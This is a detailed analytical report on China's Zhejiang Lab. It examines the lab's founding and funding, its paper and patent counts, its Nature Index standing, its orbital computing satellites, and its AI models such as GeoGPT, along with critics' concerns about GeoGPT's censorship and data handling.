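# Zhejiang Lab: research output, rankings and outside assessments

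## What Zhejiang Lab is and how much public money it receives

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is a research institute in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province on China's east coast. The provincial government founded it in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba, and the province is its main funder. The lab calls its field intelligent computing, meaning computing systems built for AI, and AI used to run computing and do science. In July 2023 it had 2,200 employees. Its staff write research papers, file patents and train AI models, and since 2025 they have operated satellites that process data in orbit.

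Public documents settle fairly well what sort of institution this is. They come much less close to settling what it costs.

### Founders and legal form

The lab began with a Zhejiang provincial government notice of 21 August 2017 that set out its aims and structure (浙江省人民政府, 2017). China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) reports that it opened on 6 September with five research fields: network computing, artificial intelligence, information security, "barrier-free perception" (sensing), and smart manufacturing and robotics.

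The notice describes the structure as "one body, two cores, many points". The body is the lab, which the three founders fund jointly, and the cores are Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The points are other universities, institutes and companies, state-owned and private, whose people and facilities the lab was meant to use. A director runs the lab under a council.

It is only partly clear what each founder contributes. The province supplies money, and in the notice it also told its departments and the local governments to help with policy and construction. The notice names Zhejiang University and Alibaba as funders too, but gives no amounts or shares. *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab* (Dou, 2017) reported that the two would play key roles in attracting research teams and partners from colleges and businesses. Alibaba's contribution is the least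 clear. In July 2023 Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, described the lab as sponsored by the province and co-organised by Zhejiang University, with no mention of Alibaba. This may be shorthand, or Alibaba may never have contributed much money, and the provincial documents contain no figure that would settle the question.

The provincial government classed the lab as a "new-type" research institution with mixed ownership. New-type R&D institutions (新型研发机构) are a Chinese legal and policy category of research bodies, often with several founders, that have more freedom over hiring and spending than traditional state institutes. Zhou Guohui, who took part in planning the lab, explains the appeal of this model in a July 2026 commentary, *飞来峰丨从“参与者”到“引领者”* (Zhou, 2026). The lab belongs neither to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main network of state institutes, nor to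 the universities under the Ministry of Education. He writes that government provides direction and steady support, while market methods provide flexibility and efficiency. He sums up the lab's approach to staff as choosing the right people, paying them enough, supporting them and then leaving them alone.

That is a founder's view of his own lab, and the lab's freedom has limits. Despite its "mixed ownership", it is not a private company. A provincial government ordered its creation, and a Communist Party secretary, Tong Guili, serves alongside its director.

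The lab applies the new-type label to itself in its rules on grants to outside researchers, which it revised in September 2022 (之江实验室, 2022). The rules allow the lab, which has 2,200 employees of its own, to pay a scientist elsewhere up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for a project of one to two years. Some grants support the lab's own large projects, and others support exploratory work in its main fields. One stated purpose of the scheme is to widen the lab's academic influence.

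### Provincial and national laboratories

The new-type label describes how an institution operates, while its rank depends on which level of government designates it. A province designates and funds a provincial laboratory, but only the central government can designate a national one. The founders wanted national rank from the start, and the 2017 notice commits the lab to working toward a national laboratory for network information.

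Zhejiang Lab has the lower status, that of a provincial laboratory. In July 2020 the province announced four provincial laboratories and gave Zhejiang Lab the task of founding the one for intelligent science and technology, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs*. Zhejiang University, Westlake University and Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, took on the other three.

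It is not entirely clear whether the lab has since moved up. *关于2021年全省和省级预算执行情况及2022年全省和省级预算草案的报告* (浙江省财政厅, 2022), the budget report that the provincial finance department presented in January 2022, lists support for Zhejiang Lab's entry into the "national laboratory system" among the uses of its 2021 science money. The Chinese wording could mean that the lab had already entered the system or was still trying to. Four and a half years later, Zhou describes the lab as not yet on the list of national laboratories. His account deserves more weight here because he admires the lab and would have had good reason to mention the title if it held one. The two statements could both be true if the "system" includes more bodies than the list does. Either way, the lab had not become a national laboratory in its own right nearly nine years after its founding.

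### Staff, campus and directors

The lab's team grew from more than 300 people at the end of 2018 to 2,200 by July 2023. The 2018 figure comes from its first director, Zhu Shiqiang, who gave it when work began on the lab's campus, an event covered in China Daily's *Science park centering on Zhejiang Lab inaugurated in Hangzhou* (2019). Yicai Global reported that over 90 percent of the research staff held doctorates as of May 2023. This report has no headcount after July 2023.

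The campus is a science park in Hangzhou's Yuhang district with a planned area of 90.53 hectares. The plan included an AI institute, a big data center, housing, a gymnasium and a conference center. The first stage was due for completion in 2020 and the second in 2022.

On 18 July 2023 the province announced Wang Jian, then 60, as the lab's new director, and he still held the post in November 2026. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud in 2009 and managed the development of its operating system, Apsara. Before that he was an executive vice president at Microsoft Research Asia. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

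### Tracing the money

At the opening in 2017, Zhu said the lab had "the largest scale and the most investment" of any in the province. The only funding total for the lab alone comes from Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm that specialises in China and published a critical report on the lab in December 2025. The Human Rights Foundation sponsored the work, and its press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), puts provincial funding at "at least $1.25 billion" without giving years or a source. An NTD news report, *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), dates the money to 2021 through 2023.

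At the exchange rates of those years, $1.25 billion is about 8.4 billion yuan, or 2.8 billion a year. That would be nearly 1.3 million yuan a year for each of 2,200 employees, including spending on buildings and computers.

The closest match in the province's final accounts for 2023, 浙江省财政厅's *浙江省2023年一般公共预算收支决算表*, is a line called "laboratories and related facilities". Final accounts record actual, not planned, spending. The province spent 2.726 billion yuan under this heading in 2023. This was 98.8 percent of the previous year's spending, according to the accounts, which implies about 2.76 billion yuan for 2022.

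These sums are close to 2.8 billion a year, but the budget line covers laboratories in general, not only Zhejiang Lab. If Strategy Risks is right and the money arrived in equal yearly amounts, Zhejiang Lab would have received slightly more than the whole line in both 2022 and 2023, which cannot have happened.

Several things could explain Strategy Risks' figure of $1.25 billion. The lab may have received much more in 2021 than in the two years after. Money may also have reached it under other budget headings, such as talent programmes and research projects, or from outside the general budget, since Chinese provinces also spend through separate government funds and bonds. Or Strategy Risks may have added up budgets instead of actual spending, or counted money meant for several laboratories. Nobody can tell which without seeing its calculations. The figure is best treated as an outside claim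 that is of roughly the right order of magnitude for the province's total laboratory spending but unconfirmed for this lab.

The 2023 accounts mention Zhejiang Lab by name once. The province spent 82 percent of what it had budgeted for laboratories, which implies a budget of about 3.32 billion yuan and a shortfall of about 600 million. The finance department attributes the shortfall mainly to paying for the research buildings in Zhejiang Lab's second phase according to construction progress. If this is the stage that planners had meant to finish in 2022, it was running late.

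The accounts do not break the lab's spending down any further into salaries, equipment and construction, so high construction spending in any of these years would make its research look more expensive than it was.

The finance department also publishes larger totals for science, which are easy to mistake for the lab's income. Its January 2022 report lists 3.8 billion yuan for 2021 and a planned 5.935 billion for 2022, and the 2023 accounts list 5.2 billion. Each total covers a different mix of laboratories and other projects. One of these projects is the Chengxi corridor, a belt of science and technology development in Hangzhou.

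| Year | What the money covers | Province's figure (yuan) | Zhejiang Lab's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Provincial laboratories, Zhejiang Lab's entry into the national system, the Chengxi corridor, innovation centers, talent teams | 3.8 billion provided | Not found |
| 2022 | National and provincial laboratories, innovation centers, research on key technologies | 5.935 billion planned | Not found |
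| 2022 | Laboratories and related facilities | About 2.76 billion spent (calculated from the 2023 accounts) | Not found |
| 2023 | Provincial laboratories, the Chengxi corridor, large national research facilities | 5.2 billion provided | Not found |
| 2023 | Laboratories and related facilities | 2.726 billion spent | Not found |
| 2024 onward | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The rows for a single year overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The increase from 3.8 to 5.935 billion is not reliable evidence of a change in Zhejiang Lab's funding, because the lab's share could have risen or fallen. There is no figure in yuan for the lab alone in any year. The lab's own accounts, if it publishes them, would be the obvious source.

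In July 2020 the news site CnTechPost published *China's Zhejiang province plans to invest over 10 billion yuan* (CnTechPost, 2020), but that money was for Hupan Lab, not Zhejiang Lab. Hupan Lab, also known in English as Lakeside Lab, is the provincial laboratory that the DAMO Academy was to develop. The two labs are easy to confuse because both are in Hangzhou and have ties to Alibaba.

### The 2023 reorganisation

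The lab restructured in the same month that Wang Jian arrived, and calls the change its "second start-up" (二次创业). Until then it had grown largely by adding research centers. On one day in September 2018, for example, it announced five, for robots, machine learning, chips, healthcare data and internet search, according to China Daily's *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development* (2018). By 2023 it had 32 centers.

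The fullest account of what went wrong is *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”* (Jiang, 2026), by Jiang Yun, a reporter for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The lab concluded that its units had become rigid. Projects, money and staff stayed inside each center, nobody could move resources between centers, and the lab could not put together a team when a large task came along. It had given each project to a principal investigator, a lead scientist with his or her own group, which is common in university departments but not well suited to a satellite programme.

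The lab replaced the 32 centers with eight and narrowed its purpose to intelligent computing and the use of AI in science. It reappointed its managers and reassigned staff, tasks and resources. Alongside the centers it created four mission departments (总体部), each of which draws people from several centers to deliver one large project:

- a computing cluster
- a hub for scientific data
- scientific AI models
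- a constellation of computing satellites

Each mission department has two heads, a chief engineer who runs the technical work and a commander who runs the administration. Li Shunbin, who manages research at the lab, uses a military comparison in which the mission departments fight and the centers build. The centers are permanent and keep improving their own methods and products, while each mission department takes what it needs from them and is responsible for the finished system.

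The lab's managers say this arrangement has made it faster. Li Chao, the chief engineer for the satellites, told Jiang that the old system could not have taken the first twelve from approval to orbit in 287 days. He may well be right, but the evidence is thin. The praise comes from people who designed or lead the new structure, speaking in a state newspaper, and there is no comparable project from before 2023. The mission departments also arrived at about the same time as a new director, a narrower programme and a boom in AI, so their effect is hard to isolate.

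In March 2024 the lab began training its own AI model builders because it could not match the pay at large technology companies, where the best earn ten million yuan a year, according to the lab's personnel chief. Each "seed class" takes people off their normal jobs for between 45 days and six months to build a particular AI model together. Entry required only some experience with large models and basic programming. The first classes were for the lab's own employees, and later ones took in people from companies, universities and ministries. Jiang counts 35 classes and more than 1,600 people trained by November 2026. Zhou, writing four months earlier, counts just over 600, but he includes only those able to handle every stage of building a large model. Many trainees came from some 30 partner organisations, so neither number can be added to the lab's 2,200 staff.

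## Counting its papers and patents, and its place in the Nature Index

Zhejiang Lab's papers and patents are hard to count. The largest public count of its papers covers a period that includes fifteen years before the lab was founded. The patent count that is easiest to find leaves out Chinese patents, which are probably the majority of the lab's patents.

### Why the largest paper count is probably too high

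The largest figure comes from the Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative (COKI), an Australian project that tracks how much of the world's research is free to read. COKI's *Zhejiang Lab*, with data updated on 12 August 2026, lists about 14,000 publications from 2002 to 2025 and 265,000 citations for the lab, or about 19 citations per publication. COKI's *Zhejiang University* lists 314,000 publications and 9.2 million citations for the university, or about 29 per publication. The gap is poor evidence about quality because citations accumulate over years and the lab is young.

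Some of the 14,000 cannot be the lab's own work, since the provincial notice that created the lab dates from August 2017. The count starts in 2002, but this does not show how many are wrongly attributed, because one stray paper from that year would be enough.

The likely cause is the lab's name. Large databases use software to match the address printed on a paper to an institution. Zhejiang has many "provincial key laboratories", mostly units inside universities and hospitals, such as the Zhejiang Provincial Key Laboratory of Applied Chemistry at Zhejiang University. Software that matches only the words "Zhejiang" and "Laboratory" would credit that unit's papers to Zhejiang Lab. Software can also wrongly attach a scientist's present employer to papers written in an earlier job.

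If key laboratories are the problem, COKI's list should include many papers on medicine and biology, and it seems to. About 3,100 of the lab's publications, or 22 percent, have a copy in PubMed Central, an American archive of biomedical research. Only 255 have a copy on arXiv, where computer scientists and physicists post their work, though one would expect a computing lab to have more papers there than in PubMed Central.

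Judging by where its publications are held, the lab also looks more biomedical than Zhejiang University, which has a large medical school. Subject archives such as PubMed Central hold over 20 percent of the lab's publications and about 15 percent of the university's. Preprint servers such as arXiv hold between 3 and 4 percent for both.

This is good evidence that some papers were misassigned, but it isn't enough to tell how many. PubMed Central also holds papers from general science and engineering journals, and the lab does some real medical work (it opened a research center for healthcare data in 2018). COKI may also miss many arXiv copies. Reading the addresses on a few hundred of the 14,000 papers, chosen at random, would settle the question.

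The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international patent applications, also provides data that put a rough upper limit on Zhejiang Lab's article count. *Hangzhou, China*, a profile from WIPO's 2024 ranking of science and technology clusters, names the area's three largest publishers of scientific articles over five years as Zhejiang University (34,539), Zhejiang University of Technology (6,648) and Hangzhou Dianzi University (3,624). Zhejiang Lab is not among them, so by WIPO's count it had at most 3,624 articles in that time.

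Both sources can be right only if more than 10,000 of COKI's papers fall outside WIPO's five years, or are of a kind that WIPO leaves out or credits to someone else. That is possible, since COKI's figures run to 2025 and the lab was still growing, but these reasons may not account for so many papers.

Searches did not find the lab's own total for its papers or patents. The lab tends to present its work as a list of achievements. In September 2022 it held its largest results event yet, and 浙江日报 (2022), the provincial newspaper, reported more than ten results, including a system for running jobs across different kinds of computer. Jiang's 2026 account of the reorganisation gives figures for satellites, AI models and their users, but no total for papers or patents.

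Searches also found no yearly counts for the lab from OpenAlex, a free research index that many other services use. Such counts would need the same checking. Rankless' *Zhejiang University*, a profile that uses OpenAlex data, warns of incomplete records and of trouble telling authors apart.

### Joint affiliations and grants to outsiders

Paper counts could overstate the lab's output even if a database matched every address correctly. Many scientists have two employers and list both on their papers. Full counting gives an institution one point for any paper with its name on it, so a single paper by a professor with posts at Zhejiang University and the lab earns a point for each. There is nothing improper about joint affiliation, but it means that a full count measures how many papers the lab had some part in, which can be far more than it produced.

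The lab has full-time dual appointees (全职双聘). Its 2022 rules on open projects, the grants it gives to outside researchers, bar them from applying, along with the rest of its full-time staff. The number of dual appointees and the number of papers they account for are not public.

Outside work can also enter the lab's totals through the grants themselves. Applicants must be 45 or younger and have a doctorate or a senior professional title. A panel of at least five experts, two or more of them from the lab, marks each proposal out of 100. Proposals must score at least 80, and the lab funds no more than three projects on any one topic. Each leader of a major lab project can also commission up to two projects a year without this competition.

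The rules require grantees to acknowledge the lab in their papers with the English wording "Sponsored by Zhejiang Lab Open Research Project", followed by the grant number, but do not require them to list it as an affiliation. The acknowledgement alone should not add to a count based on affiliations. Each grantee also signs a contract that settles how the lab and the grantee's employer share the results, and this contract could include requirements beyond the general rules.

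The grants can also add to the lab's paper count indirectly. The grantee's employer receives 60 percent of the money, and the other 40 percent stays at the lab, where the grantee can spend it on research, team building and academic exchange. Researchers who spend time at the lab on this money may well list it as a second address on their papers. Grantees from abroad can apply as individuals if their employers agree, and all of their money normally stays at the lab.

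The rules are much stricter about patents. The lab must appear as the first responsible institution on any patent, software, technical standard or chip layout that comes out of a grant. So the scheme can add directly to the lab's patent total, even when an outsider did most of the inventing.

In 2022 the lab ran a joint fund with the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computing. The call for proposals, CCF (2022), covers eight areas, from cryptography to two-legged robots. Neither the number of grants nor the number of resulting papers is available, so it is hard to tell how much the fund matters.

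### Patents

A patent total can include both applications, which a patent office may refuse, and grants, which give the owner an enforceable right. A single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) is a further step away from a grant, because no office issues worldwide patents. The applicant must later ask each country's or region's office to grant its own patent.

The most detailed list available of the lab's patents and trademarks is IPqwery's *Zhejiang Lab*, from a commercial database. In February 2025 it had 462 records under the lab's name, 459 for patents or applications and three for trademarks. Of these records, 255 were international, 206 American and one Canadian.

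IPqwery lists 377 records as "Registered / In Force" and 85 as pending. The first figure is higher than the number of patents the lab held because it includes PCT applications, which are only requests. One such application, which the lab filed in September 2023 for a method of speeding up neural networks, has a publication number but no grant number.

If every international record carries the "in force" label, the 85 pending records must be nearly all American. Subtracting 85 from 206 leaves roughly 120 granted American patents. One of them, for a way of updating network software piece by piece, was filed in August 2024 and granted less than six months later, in January 2025.

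The 459 patent records cover fewer than 459 inventions because the same invention can appear more than once. For example, a method for matching point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce, appears first as an international application and then as an American one. Joint ownership also adds to the total, as joint affiliation does for papers. The lab and Zhejiang University share a patent application for a way to send signals using a levitated particle, and both can count it.

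The subjects fit the lab's description of its work. The four largest categories are machine-learning methods, neural-network structure, allocation of computing resources and image analysis. Medical diagnosis is fifth, with 15 records, which suggests that some of the biomedical papers in COKI's list are genuine.

IPqwery's *Zhejiang University* shows 1,744 international and 1,195 American records from about the same time. In total, the university had a little over six times as many records as the lab, but 22 times as many papers by COKI's count. The lab therefore seems to file more foreign patents per paper than the university does, and the difference would be larger if COKI has credited the lab with papers that belong to others. The patent rule for grantees may explain part of the difference.

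WIPO's Hangzhou profile gives official PCT figures for only the three largest applicants. Over the five years, Alibaba filed 1,963 applications, Zhejiang University 1,086 and the payments company Alipay 682. The lab is not among them, so it filed no more than 682, which is consistent with IPqwery's figure of 255.

The largest gap is domestic Chinese patents, which IPqwery's list leaves out. A Chinese institute normally files at home first and takes only some of its inventions abroad. Searches found no official Chinese count for the lab. Any such count could include "utility models", a lesser right that China grants after a lighter examination, because some totals add these to invention patents.

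| Measure | Figure for Zhejiang Lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2002–2025 (COKI) | About 14,000 | Probably includes other laboratories' papers |
| Articles over five years (WIPO) | At most 3,624 | A ceiling, not a count |
| Foreign and international patent records, February 2025 (IPqwery) | 459 | Mixes applications with grants |
| American patents granted, February 2025 | About 120 | Calculated from IPqwery's totals |
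| Chinese patents | Not found | |
| The lab's own totals | Not found | |

### The Nature Index

The Nature Index ranks institutions by the articles they publish in a short list of leading journals. At one stage the list covered 146 journals and about 75,000 articles a year, according to *New Nature Index data shows China on top for natural sciences* from Springer Nature, the index's publisher. This selection makes the index much less vulnerable than COKI to large numbers of minor papers, but it also leaves out most of what any institution publishes.

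The Nature Index has two measures. An institution's Count is the number of articles with at least one author from that institution. Share, Springer Nature's main measure, divides one point for each article among all its authors.

If an article has four authors, one of whom works for both Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University, each author receives a quarter of the point, or 0.25. The author with two employers splits that quarter equally between them, so the lab has a Share of 0.125 and a Count of 1. If the other three authors work only for the university, it has a Share of 0.875 and also a Count of 1. The two Counts therefore total 2 for one article, although the Shares total 1.

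A joint affiliation therefore adds one to the lab's Count without lowering the university's, but any Share the lab gains from it comes out of the university's Share.

An institution's Count can be much higher than its Share. Nature Index's *Zhejiang Academy of Agricultural Sciences (ZAAS), CAAS* covers another research institute in the province for the year to November 2023. Across the seven journals listed there, the academy had a Count of 15 and a Share of about 2.5, an average of one-sixth of the credit for each article.

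Searches found no Nature Index page for Zhejiang Lab, and no Count, Share or rank for it in any year. Its score is not necessarily zero or low, but any claim about the lab's place in the index needs a source, and readers should check which institution that source describes.

Zhejiang University's Nature Index result is easily mistaken for the lab's. In the 2026 edition, the university overtook Harvard to lead the academic table, as Shi reported in *China’s Zhejiang University tops Harvard in Nature Index world academic rankings*. According to Zhejiang University, Harvard came second and Chinese universities took the other nine places in the top ten, but the Hangzhou government's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026) gives all ten places to Chinese institutions. The university helped to found the lab, and some of its professors may work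 there, but the index credits a university for papers that list it as an affiliation.

The Nature Index would be a poor test of a computing lab because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and for most of its history the index covered only journals. The 2026 edition added 17 journals in applied science, 15 in social science and the proceedings of one conference, so most leading AI conferences are still missing. A low score for Zhejiang Lab could just mean that its researchers publish in venues the index does not cover, and a high score would mostly reflect its work in fields like physics and biology.

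### Cost per paper

Strategy Risks puts the lab's provincial funding from 2021 to 2023 at $1.25 billion, though this total is unconfirmed. There is no reliable count of the lab's papers for those years, so the best available calculation gives a minimum cost per paper under a set of assumptions.

The scale on COKI's yearly chart for the lab goes up to 3,000, which suggests that the lab published no more than 3,000 papers in any year. Three years would then have produced at most 9,000 papers, and dividing $1.25 billion by 9,000 gives a cost of about $139,000 per paper under full counting.

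Fractional counting raises the apparent cost per paper because the lab gets only part of the credit. Nobody has published the lab's average share, so the last two rows below use invented values to show how much the share affects the cost per paper.

| Assumption | Papers credited to the lab | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper in COKI's list, whatever its year | 14,000 | $89,000 |
| COKI's maximum for three years, full counting | 9,000 | $139,000 |
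| The same, if the lab earned half of each paper | 4,500 | $278,000 |
| The same, if it earned an eighth of each paper | 1,125 | $1.1 million |

The result changes twelvefold even though the lab's work is the same. The funding figure is also uncertain. If the true sum were half as large, every cost in the table would halve.

Better data would fix some of these problems, but not the flaws in the measure itself. It counts the whole budget as spending on papers, when the same money also paid for buildings, computers, patents and engineering. A computing cluster may serve researchers for years after the province has paid for it, and papers often appear a year or more after the work behind them. The calculation also leaves out money from other institutions. When a university pays most of a professor's salary and the paper also carries the lab's name, the paper appears to cost less than it did.

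Mistakes in the data can make the lab look efficient. Its apparent cost per paper falls whenever a database wrongly assigns it a hospital paper. It also falls when an outside scientist adds the lab as a second address, whether or not the lab contributed much to the research. A fair comparison with another institute would need audited figures for research spending alone, a hand-checked list of papers and the same counting method for both.

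## Its satellites and AI models, and its standing among Chinese AI labs

Since 2023 Zhejiang Lab has organised itself around projects such as satellites and AI models, which paper counts largely miss. A satellite adds nothing to the count, and an AI model used by thousands of scientists may add only a technical report. The projects exist, and some are open to outsiders, but it is hard to tell how well they work because nearly every performance figure comes from the lab, its partners, or state media quoting them.

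### Instruments and software before 2023

浙江日报 fully describes three of the projects the lab presented in September 2022. One is Yaoguang (之江瑶光), an operating system that pools different kinds of computers so that users don't have to rewrite their programs for each. Work began in October 2021, and version 1.0 was in testing by the time of the presentation. The lab aimed to lose less than 10 percent of the computing power when pooling the machines.

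The lab and Zhejiang University also designed an instrument that holds a tiny particle in beams of light and measures the force on it, down to 4.2 × 10⁻²³ newtons. The team compared this figure with published ones for other instruments, had experts run an acceptance test, and called the device's performance the best in the world. The newspaper does not name the experts. The third project was a machine that uses ten laser beams at once to carve structures as fine as 20 to 50 nanometers. The lab had built more than one prototype and was offering them to other researchers.

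An astronomy discovery has the best outside check of the results in the newspaper's account. In June 2022 the journal *Nature* published the discovery of the first persistently active fast radio burst, a source of brief, intense flashes of radio waves. 浙江日报 credits the lab's scientists, who used its software to search data from FAST, China's giant radio telescope. Publication in *Nature* is good evidence for the discovery, but it doesn't show how much the lab contributed.

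The 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, went to a simulation of a quantum circuit on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards the prize, lists Zhejiang Lab among the winning team's institutions, along with the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Research Center for Quantum Sciences. This shared prize is a stronger credential than anything at the 2022 event.

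### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

Observation satellites normally send raw data to ground stations, where computers analyze it. Dai (2026) reports in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* that less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. A satellite with an AI model on board can detect that clouds have spoiled a picture and plan another attempt, or send down a short answer instead of the image. In the Three-Body Computing Constellation, satellites can also pass data to each other and share a task.

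A Long March 2D rocket carried the first twelve satellites into orbit on 14 May 2025. OODA Loop's *China launches first of 2,800 satellites for AI space computing constellation* names the lab and ADA Space, a commercial satellite company, as the project's leaders. Jiang counts 26 companies in the first mission. The lab's policy is not to build or own satellites, so it deserves credit for starting the project and for much of the computing technology, but not for the whole constellation.

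Dai reports that the most powerful satellite in the first group can perform 744 trillion operations per second (744 TOPS). *China launched AI data processing directly in orbit* gives this figure for every satellite and a total of 5,000 TOPS for the group. Those two figures can't both be right, because twelve satellites at 744 TOPS each would total about 8,900 TOPS. If the 5,000 total is correct, the average satellite has a little over half the power of the best one.

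Five POPS is small by the standards of ground computing. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-center chip from 2022, at about 2 POPS for 8-bit arithmetic, so the twelve satellites together may match two or three of these chips. The lab's own cluster in Zhejiang has ten thousand accelerator cards. Jiang also reports that the constellation has more computing power than any other of its kind. This may well be true, since few others exist.

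The lab plans to have 1,000 satellites with a combined 1,000 POPS by about 2032. They would average 1 POPS each, more than the best satellite in the first group. The lab would also have to launch satellites much faster. Jiang's total of 17 satellites in November 2026 is only five more than the lab and its partners launched eighteen months earlier, and reaching 1,000 by the end of 2032 would require launching about 160 a year.

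*AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit*, an article in the specialist newsletter China in Space, lists a second and a third group of satellites for 2026, with fourteen in the third. Jiang's figure of 17 is too low to include that third group. The newsletter also attributes the plan for 2,800 satellites to ADA Space and gives a date of around 2035, though some reports attach the plan to the constellation as a whole.

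The number of AI models in orbit has grown faster than the number of satellites. It was ten in February 2026, according to EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026), then 20 in July according to the state news agency Xinhua, and 28 in November according to Jiang. A model counts once it has run in orbit, however well it performs. For four uses, there are some details:

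| Use | Reported result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection, 12 November 2025 | During routine imaging, a model spotted a fire in northwest China, probably burning straw, and outlined the flames and smoke | Missed fires and false alarms |
| Water mapping, 6 February 2026 | Three satellites worked together to pick out bodies of water under ice | Accuracy against a survey on the ground |
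| Gamma-ray bursts | 99 percent accuracy; processing in seconds instead of hours; tens of kilobytes a day to send down instead of hundreds of megabytes | Number of bursts, and false alarms |
| Weather forecasting, satellite launched 24 July 2026 | Forecasts in minutes instead of hours | Accuracy of the forecasts |

China Youth Daily gives the dates of the fire and water trials, and Dai gives the results for gamma-ray bursts. The saving in data is the most convincing of these results because it follows directly from sending down a conclusion instead of the raw data. The 99 percent figure is harder to interpret, because a model that always answered "no burst" could score just as well if nearly all the signals in the test were something else.

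Other organisations have put their own technology on the constellation. The weather satellite carries models from Fudan University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and a Hangzhou company, Zhejiang Online reported in July 2026. A second satellite on the same rocket carries a Chinese graphics chip from MetaX and one of the lab's models, which plans the satellite's tasks and monitors its health. These organisations are using the constellation, but all of them are partners with an interest in the project's success. None of the results in the table comes from an outside group's own test.

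Wang Jian, the lab's director, says there is no hurry to decide what the constellation is for. He says that nobody could imagine washing machines or refrigerators when electricity was new, and that infrastructure is valuable because it leaves room for other people's ideas. This is a fair argument for an experiment with a dozen satellites, but a weaker one for a thousand, which would have to compete with more ground stations and better data compression. The reported trials do not compare the satellites with these alternatives.

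### The science model 021 and the genome model Genos

Less is public about 021, the lab's general model for science. Jiang reports that the lab trained it from scratch, that it has 236 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and that it is meant to reason across scientific fields and types of data. He gives no test scores and does not say whether outsiders can download it. The model's size shows that the lab can run a large training job, but is little evidence of how good the model is at science.

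Genos is a model of the human genome that learns patterns in DNA sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. One of the lab's "seed classes" built it with the life-science institute of BGI, a Chinese genomics company. Jiang calls it the first human genome model with ten billion parameters and a world leader, but he doesn't specify what it leads in. *GENEB* (2026) examines why genomic models are hard to compare. To support the claim that Genos leads, someone would have to test it and its rivals on the same tasks, such as picking out harmful mutations that none of them had seen in training.

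### GeoGPT: users and test results

GeoGPT has a longer public record than either of these models. It answers questions about the earth sciences, summarises documents and draws charts. Users can choose between versions built on Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the French company Mistral, according to *GeoGPT: An Update* by Ludden and colleagues. The lab's additions include further training on geoscience and a retrieval system that finds relevant papers and gives them to the model before it answers.

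The project released GeoGPT to the public in late April 2025 and reports rapid early growth:

- more than 22,000 registered users by 3 May 2025, according to DDE (2025), the Deep-time Digital Earth programme, an international geoscience project that supported GeoGPT's development
- more than 40,000 scientists in 135 countries by 13 July 2025, according to Zhong Lun, the lab's law firm
- 56,000 in 145 countries by July 2026, according to Xinhua
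- more than 60,000 by November 2026, according to Jiang

If these figures all count the same thing, GeoGPT gained about 18,000 users in ten weeks and then only 16,000 in the following year. The figures appear to count everyone who has ever signed up. Monthly active users would be a better measure of GeoGPT's value, but none of the four sources includes that number.

GeoGPT's developers tested it themselves in *GeoGPT-RAG Technical Report* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from 1,000 papers in GeoGPT's own library, and kept 938 after removing flawed ones. GPT-4o also graded each GeoGPT answer by the share of statements in the reference answer that it included. GeoGPT scored 53 percent without retrieval and 67 percent with it.

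Retrieval helps, which is unsurprising because the questions come from papers in the library. But GeoGPT left out a third of the expected content even though the system had found the right passage among its top eight results 96 percent of the time. The measure also penalises only omissions, not false statements.

In a separate test, specialists judged GeoGPT's answers to 70 questions about petroleum exploration and marked 60 of them (85.7 percent) correct. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 76 to 92 percent. In both tests, Huang and colleagues report scores only for GeoGPT, so the results don't show whether it outperforms an ordinary chatbot. Ludden and colleagues promised benchmarking, with regular summaries from GeoGPT's governance committee, once the public release was complete.

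### Geoscientists' concerns about censorship and data

GeoGPT's main critic is Paul Cleverley, a geologist and computer scientist at Robert Gordon University in Scotland. In 2024 he tried an early version, which ran on Qwen, and found that it gave no sources and censored some of its answers to his geoscience questions, not always openly. He described this in *Geoscience AI in crisis?* but did not list the questions, so readers cannot repeat the test. Four leaders of Deep-time Digital Earth replied that GeoGPT also used Llama, that his experience was months out of date, and that none of them had noticed censorship and they thought it unlikely in a geology system.

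Cleverley then wrote *Advancing transparent and ethical AI* with co-authors including the acting president of the Geological Society of America and the chief executive of the Geological Society of London. They noted that GeoGPT's terms of use prohibited content that "tarnishes the image of the state". They also suspected that the developers had trained GeoGPT on paywalled articles, because an early version could answer very specific questions whose answers seemed to appear only in those articles.

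The developers changed GeoGPT to cite the papers behind its answers and connected international users to servers in Singapore. In *GeoGPT: Concerns remain*, from April 2025, Cleverley welcomed these steps but noted that the clause about the state's image still applied to the international version. Richard Chuchla and John Ludden, who chair the governance committee, answered in *Clarifications around GeoGPT use, independence and governance* that the terms had to satisfy the law in many countries, including China, and that users could choose a model that was not Chinese. Having that choice probably reduces the risk of censored answers, but it does not remove a rule about what users may ask.

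The two sides also disagree about what happens to users' data. Chuchla and Ludden say that GeoGPT does not keep what users upload and never uses it without explicit consent. Cleverley replied in *GeoGPT: Data Security Risks* that until April 2025 the terms had given the lab a permanent licence to store and use people's prompts. He acknowledged that this clause was gone, but another still warned that anyone who closed an account would lose their "historical information", which implies that GeoGPT stores some. He also objected that Chinese law lets the government demand data from the lab without users' knowledge, which matters most for unpublished maps of minerals or oil.

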